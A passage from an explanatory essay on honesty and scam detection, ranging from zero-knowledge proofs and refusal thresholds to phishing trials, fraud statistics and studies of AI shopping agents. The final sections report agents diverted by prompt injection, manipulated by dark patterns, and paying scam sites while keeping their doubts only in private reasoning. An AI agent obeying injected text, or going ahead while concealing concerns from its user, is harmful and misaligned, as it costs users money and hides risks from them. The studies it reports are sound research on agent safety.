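One of their examples works much like the test with the balls. A number is a *quadratic residue* modulo 7 if it has the same remainder as some square number when divided by 7. Squares that are not multiples of 7 leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4, so 3 is not a quadratic residue. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a quadratic residue. The verifier secretly picks a number, say 5, and squares it, which gives 25 and a remainder of 4. She then tosses a coin to decide whether to send him the 4, or to multiply it by 3 to get 12 and send him the remainder, 5. He can tell which she did, because 4 is a quadratic residue and 5 is not. If 3 had been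 a quadratic residue, both messages would have been residues, and he could only have guessed.

Anyone can check the case of 7 directly. For some very large numbers, nobody knows a fast way to check, so the verifier has to rely on a test like this.

Goldwasser and colleagues also asked how much else the verifier learns. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if she learns essentially nothing from it except that the claim is true. The simple test may fail this standard if she cheats. She could send the number 42 instead of one made according to the rules, and use the prover's answer to learn whether 42 is a quadratic residue. Goldwasser and colleagues give a more elaborate version that prevents this. Such proofs matter for judging honesty because they let an honest party support his claim without revealing information he may have good reason to keep secret.

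Shamir (1990), in *IP = PSPACE*, showed that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take impossibly long. "Moderate" means that the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A powerful prover could convince a much weaker verifier of the answer without going through every possible game with her.

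A random check can replace a long calculation. For example, suppose the prover claims that the four values of *x* + 2*xy*, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, add up to 5. The correct total is 4.

1. The verifier asks for a straight-line formula in *x* that gives the sum of the two values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. The correct formula is 4*x*.
2. The results of 4*x* for *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 4, so the prover must give a false formula to support his claim. He chooses 5*x*.
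3. She picks a number at random from a large range, say *x* = 17. His formula gives 85, but the two values are 17 and 51, which add up to 68.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula is very unlikely to pass this check. With 30 variables instead of two, there would be over a billion values to add, but she could deal with the variables one at a time in 30 rounds.

### Claims about the future

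Interactive proofs require a precise claim that is already true or false. Few claims in ordinary trade are mathematical, but a buyer can use the same kind of random check on physical goods. If a fifth of the boxes in a shipment of 200 are empty and she opens 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are full is only about 1%. If the seller picks the 20 boxes, the buyer learns very little from opening them.

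These methods do not cover promises. A seller can prove that he has the goods today, but not that he will deliver them on Friday. He may not have decided yet, and even if he could prove that he intends to deliver, he could still change his mind.

A buyer who must rely on a promise therefore needs to consider the seller's incentives. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, model someone who deals with a series of partners and, before each encounter, announces what he intends to do. He can build a reputation for keeping his word, which gives later partners some reason to believe him. But as in Sobel's model, a good record is weak evidence if the next deal is much larger than any before it.

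A seller can reduce the need for trust by leaving the goods with an escrow agent. The buyer can check that the agent has them before she pays, provided she chose the agent herself.

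## How well people and AI agents detect scams, and what suspicion costs

Even good evidence rarely makes a buyer certain that an offer is honest, so she has to decide how much doubt to accept. Suppose she would gain *G* from the offer if it is honest and lose *L* if it is a scam, and the chance of a scam is *p*. Accepting is worth (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* to her on average, and refusing is worth nothing. She should therefore refuse when

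*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

At 60% off, the £1,000 camera offered a gain of £600 if the offer was honest and a loss of £400 if it was a scam, so accepting was worthwhile on average only if fewer than 60% of such offers were scams. About 59% were, which made them barely worth accepting. At 80% off, the threshold rose to 80%, but 91% of the offers were scams, so they were not worth accepting.

The threshold is much lower when someone risks a large sum for a small gain. If a saver can earn an extra £500 by moving £50,000 to a new account, she should refuse once the chance of a scam reaches 1%.

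Both amounts are easy to get wrong. *L* is everything the other party could take, which may be far more than the first payment. *G* is the gain over her next-best option, so it is small if a shop she trusts sells the same camera for £20 more. The formula also treats every pound as equally valuable, so someone who could lose her home should use a lower threshold.

### Why most alarms about rare scams are false

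The chance that an offer is a scam depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of scams among all the offers of that kind a person receives. Suppose a careful judge flags 90% of scams but also flags 5% of honest offers, each of which is a *false alarm*. If 1% of offers are scams, out of 10,000 offers she flags 90 of the 100 scams and 495 of the 9,900 honest offers. Only 90 of the 585 offers she flags, about 15%, are scams.

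| Base rate | Share of flagged offers that are scams | Share of unflagged offers that are scams |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

At a base rate of 1%, the judge classifies about 95% of all offers correctly, while someone who trusted everybody would classify about 99% correctly. But accuracy weights missed scams and false alarms equally, and they seldom cost the same. By the refusal rule, a 15% chance of a scam is too high if *L* is more than about 5.5 times *G*. The judge should turn down a flagged offer that risks £1,000 to save £50, and accept one that risks £100 to save £50.

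### Judging people by how they look and sound

Few people are good at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

These averages imply that people judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to 1. A buyer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a seller is lying should raise that estimate to about 23% if the seller looks dishonest and lower it to about 18% if he looks honest.

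People may be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs away. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared the two explanations in a series of meta-analyses. One of these, covering 66 kinds of behaviour in 153 samples, showed that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. Hartwig and Bond concluded that the weakness of the signs matters more than people's mistaken ideas about them. A buyer would then benefit less from learning to read faces than from asking for something a liar would find hard to produce.

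### Trust by default, or constant vigilance

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argued in his 2014 truth-default theory that people usually believe what others tell them without considering whether it is true, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. Levine thinks this default usually serves people well, because most people rarely lie and a few prolific liars tell a large share of all lies.

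Base rates support part of his case. In most lie-detection experiments, half of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, calls this practice ubiquitous. If only 10% of statements were lies, judges with the average accuracy rates Bond and DePaulo found for truths and lies would be right 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Believing everything would work badly for someone reading emails from strangers who announce lottery prizes, because most of those emails are lies.

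Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people would have stopped listening to one another long ago if listeners had no protection against being misled. They think people constantly check both the speaker and the message at a low level, much as a pedestrian on a busy street watches the people around her without thinking about it. Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) adds that most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and that people are more likely to reject a true message than to accept a false one that harms them.

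Both accounts allow for trust in ordinary conversation and for suspicion when something looks wrong. When nothing has triggered suspicion, Levine expects listeners to do no checking, while Sperber and his colleagues expect a little. The usual experiments can't settle this disagreement, because researchers tell participants that some speakers are lying, which is itself a trigger, and remove the background knowledge that a vigilant listener would use. The phantom costs that people imagine behind generous offers fit either account, since an unexplained $100 could trigger suspicion or fail a check the listener was already making.

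### Rare attacks and the limits of training

Phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money, allow a more realistic test. Researchers often analyse the results with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well a person can tell phishing from ordinary email from how readily she treats an email as phishing when she is unsure. A single accuracy score mixes the two. For example, someone who deletes half her inbox can catch most attacks even if she is bad at recognising them.

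*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) found that people who expected worse consequences from a mistake were less willing to treat an email as legitimate. This is consistent with the refusal rule, in which a larger *L* lowers the threshold.

Attacks are harder to detect when they are rare. In *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants processed 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group, and were most likely to succeed in the 1% group. A low base rate also means that a larger share of people's alarms are false. Each participant in the 1% group saw only about three attacks, though, so the experiment reveals more about the group than about any one person.

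Many employers try to keep staff alert by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation and ten simulated attacks over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees. Most of the trained employees spent very little time on the lesson.

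The content of the email made far more difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked the link in a message about their email password, but about 31% clicked the link in one about a change to holiday policy. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reported a similar pattern among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Training had no detectable effect, but click rates rose from 7% for the emails that were easiest to recognize as phishing to 15% for the hardest.

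These trials tested training as companies usually deliver it, so a longer or better course might do more. They also counted clicks, which don't always lead to losses. But the trials suggest that an employee's failure rate depends heavily on whether the attacker has found a subject she cares about.

### Who replies to a prize letter

A person can also recognise the danger and respond anyway. In *Call to Claim Your Prize*, Wood, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed people letters modelled on real mass-marketing scams and asked how willing they would be to contact the sender. Nearly half of the 211 people in the first experiment were at least somewhat willing. In the second, where the letter asked for an activation fee, about a quarter were. Willing people tended to see larger benefits and smaller risks in replying.

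This fits the refusal rule better than a theory of pure gullibility. Someone who believes in a large *G* and a small *L* has a threshold close to 100%, so even a strong suspicion of fraud won't stop her. The British scam victims who described their payments as bets at long odds reasoned the same way. Telling such a person that the letter is probably a scam may achieve less than telling her how much previous victims lost. However, Wood and colleagues measured intentions, and people may say they would ring a number when they never would.

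### What the loss figures leave out

Official statistics show how much people lose to scams they fail to detect. Victims reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this, and other online crime for the rest.

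A small share of cases causes much of the loss. Investment scams accounted for 72,984 of more than a million complaints, or about 7%. IC3 puts losses from these scams at $8.6 billion, which is 41% of the total and roughly $118,000 per complaint. Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints, 191,561, but were not among the ten costliest types of crime.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with reported losses of $15.9 billion, up from over $12 billion in 2024. Investment scams cost the most here too, at $7.9 billion. People most often reported scammers who posed as someone else, such as a bank or a government office, and reported losses to these impostors have nearly tripled since 2020. Adding the FTC and FBI totals together could count some losses twice, because the FTC also collects reports from other government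 agencies.

Many victims never report their losses. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cites an FTC estimate that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. That is around sixteen times the amount reported that year, so the estimate depends mostly on assumptions about victims who didn't report.

Losses to scams can rise without people getting worse at detecting them. If scammers sent twice as many offers and people detected them as well as before, losses would double. To measure detection, an agency would also need to know how many scams people saw and refused. Fraud reports also don't cover honest offers that people turned down for fear of being cheated.

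### The cost of refusing honest people

Psychologists can measure mistaken distrust in the laboratory. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a money game. Trusting meant handing over a sum, which then grew, and the stranger could share the larger sum or keep it all. Participants underestimated how many strangers would share, even when the researchers paid them for accurate estimates.

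Fetchenhauer and Dunning suspected that people stay too cynical about strangers because they find out when they have trusted a cheat but not when they have turned away an honest partner. In their experiment, some participants learned what a stranger had done only if they had trusted him, as in ordinary life, while others learned it every time. The second group became less cynical.

Experience alone corrects too much trust more reliably than too much suspicion, which can last because people don't see how the deals they refuse would have turned out. Suppose a trader gains £40 from each honest deal and loses £60 to each cheat, so she refuses deals when she thinks the chance of being cheated is above 40%. In fact 20% of partners cheat, and accepting every deal would earn her £20 per deal on average. If she starts out believing that 50% cheat, she refuses everyone and never learns that her estimate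 is too high. If she had instead believed that only 5% cheat, she would have accepted deals, been cheated more often than she expected, and raised her estimate towards 20%.

The trader has the same problem as a slot-machine player who stops pulling one arm and never notices that it has improved. She could occasionally accept a small deal that she would normally refuse and record the result, though a patient cheat would pass this test.

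People who doubt others' honesty sometimes trust them anyway. In *Do People Trust Too Much or Too Little?* (2009), Fetchenhauer and Dunning reported that participants handed over money more often than their own low estimates of other people's honesty would justify. Dunning and others have since suggested that people feel obliged to treat a stranger as honest because refusing would seem insulting. That would leave them exposed to scammers who act hurt when asked for proof.

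### AI agents and manipulative sellers

A buyer can now hand the whole decision to an *AI agent*, a program built on a language model that searches, negotiates and pays for her. Researchers can send an agent to the same fake shop repeatedly and count both its false alarms and the scams it misses.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market in which some agents acted for customers and others for restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as false awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors. In other versions, the descriptions contained text disguised as an instruction to the customer's agent, a technique called *prompt injection*.

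Newer and larger models mostly resisted these tactics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were fairly robust, although the strongest injected instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and injected instructions often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business.

Agents that resisted false claims could still shop badly. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. In some conditions Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. An agent that doesn't wait for alternatives cannot know *G*, which depends on what else it could have bought. The total benefit to customers also fell when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

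### When greater ability does not help

Stronger models are less clearly better at resisting *dark patterns*, website designs that push visitors into choices they did not intend, such as an expensive delivery option that is already ticked. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) compared how often dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, work on AI agents and on people. They created 600 tasks on artificial websites and collected 100 more from real ones. On the artificial sites, the dark patterns worked on the six agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, and on people in 31%. When the researchers removed the dark patterns, the agents completed at least 98% of the tasks, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

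Agents and people made different mistakes. Claims about what other customers were buying or saying worked on people 18% of the time, but on agents 60% to 94% of the time. Hidden extras, such as an item quietly added to the basket, worked on people 55% of the time, slightly more often than on the best agent.

The dark patterns worked 38.5% of the time on the smallest Qwen 2.5 VL model and 73.7% on the largest. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more vulnerable when the researchers let it reason for longer. In one example, it dismissed a pop-up advertising an air fryer as "classic marketing" when its reasoning limit was short. With a longer limit, it closed the pop-up but later treated the ad as a possible sign of quality and bought that air fryer.

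Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. Part of this trend may arise because weaker models fail before they reach the trick. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and in about half or more of its attempts, it neither finished the task nor fell for the trick. The trend also has exceptions. GPT-5 fell for slightly fewer dark patterns than the older GPT-4o in the same set-up, and OpenAI's o3 did not get worse when it reasoned for longer.

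Defences helped only partly. Describing dark patterns to the agents in advance reduced the patterns' success by 12% on average, and adding a second model to point them out reduced it by about 29%.

### Recognising a scam and paying anyway

Dark patterns usually appear on sites that do sell something. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on outright fraud. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment platforms and job offers, and rebuilt 53 legitimate sites the same way. An agent received an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and could complete it, stop or warn the user. In a separate test, the researchers asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam.

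| Model | Completed the payment or other final step on a scam site | Recognised scam sites when asked | False alarms on legitimate sites when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% |

The models that recognised the most scams did not avoid the most. DeepSeek identified 98% of the scam sites when asked, yet went through with 35% of the scams. Haiku identified the fewest but went through with about half as many as DeepSeek. When the six models were each asked directly about the sites that had previously deceived them, they identified 95% of those sites as scams.

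In 220 of the 492 cases where an agent went ahead, it had first noted a specific risk. One agent paid a 200-rouble fee to release a 100-rouble bonus, which would have been a bad deal even from an honest site. Agents that continued despite a concern usually cited the user's request. Some took a spending limit as permission to pay any fee below it, while others decided the same request did not cover terms the website had added. In 164 of the 220 cases, the concern appeared only in the model's private reasoning, so a user reading its messages would not have seen it.

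The agents went along with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. They also rarely looked for outside evidence. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

Wu and colleagues gave three of the models a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams and that they should check before paying or sharing details. The warning cut successful scams by 24 percentage points and completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. If a scam costs the user as much as an honest purchase gains them, the warning is worth giving when more than 11% of sites are scams. If a scam costs ten times as much, the threshold is about 1.2%.

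The models' accusations would also be less reliable where scams are rare. Qwen3.8 Flash recognised every scam site but wrongly accused 9% of the legitimate ones. If 1% of the sites it visited were scams, only about 10% of its accusations would be correct. Luna and Haiku raised no false alarms, but a test with only 53 legitimate sites is weak evidence that they never would. A model that misjudges 3% of legitimate sites would still judge all 53 correctly about one time in five.

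Wu and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't show whether a human shopper would have done better. They also didn't test the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Every scam site showed a warning sign before the last step, and the researchers had added the sign on about half the sites, based on how that kind of fraud works. Many fake shops outside the study give no such sign until the goods fail to arrive, so agents may do worse against them.

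### A buyer who insists on safe terms

An agent can also protect its user through the terms it accepts. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a study from the security company F-Secure, Squire (2026) had ten models play both sides of 1,200 conversations about free garden furniture. Squire instructed the seller to get a delivery fee paid in advance and gave the buyer one of four characters, ranging from credulous to guarded.

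When the seller played along, three of the buyers paid in 87% to 92% of conversations, and the guarded buyer paid in 21%. This is weak evidence about how well models detect scams, because Squire's instructions determined how suspicious each buyer was. The study is more useful for showing which demands worked.

The guarded buyer asked for evidence that the seller was a real, findable person, such as a phone number, and some sellers invented one. The buyer paid in all 24 conversations in which Kimi K3 or DeepSeek gave it a phone number. Both sides knew they could communicate only by chat, so the buyer had no way to call the number, and a liar could provide one as easily as an honest seller.

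Refusing to pay in advance worked better. The sellers played by Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro agreed to payment on delivery in 85 of their 90 conversations with the guarded buyer. The sellers played by Nemotron and Qwen more often insisted on advance payment, and the buyer left without paying in 43 of 60 conversations. In both cases the buyer kept its money without having to judge whether the seller was honest.

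Squire puts the cost of running both sides of these conversations at about 2.5 cents for each payment the seller obtained. At that price, Herley's scammer would have little reason to put doubters off with an absurd story, so such stories may become a less common warning sign.
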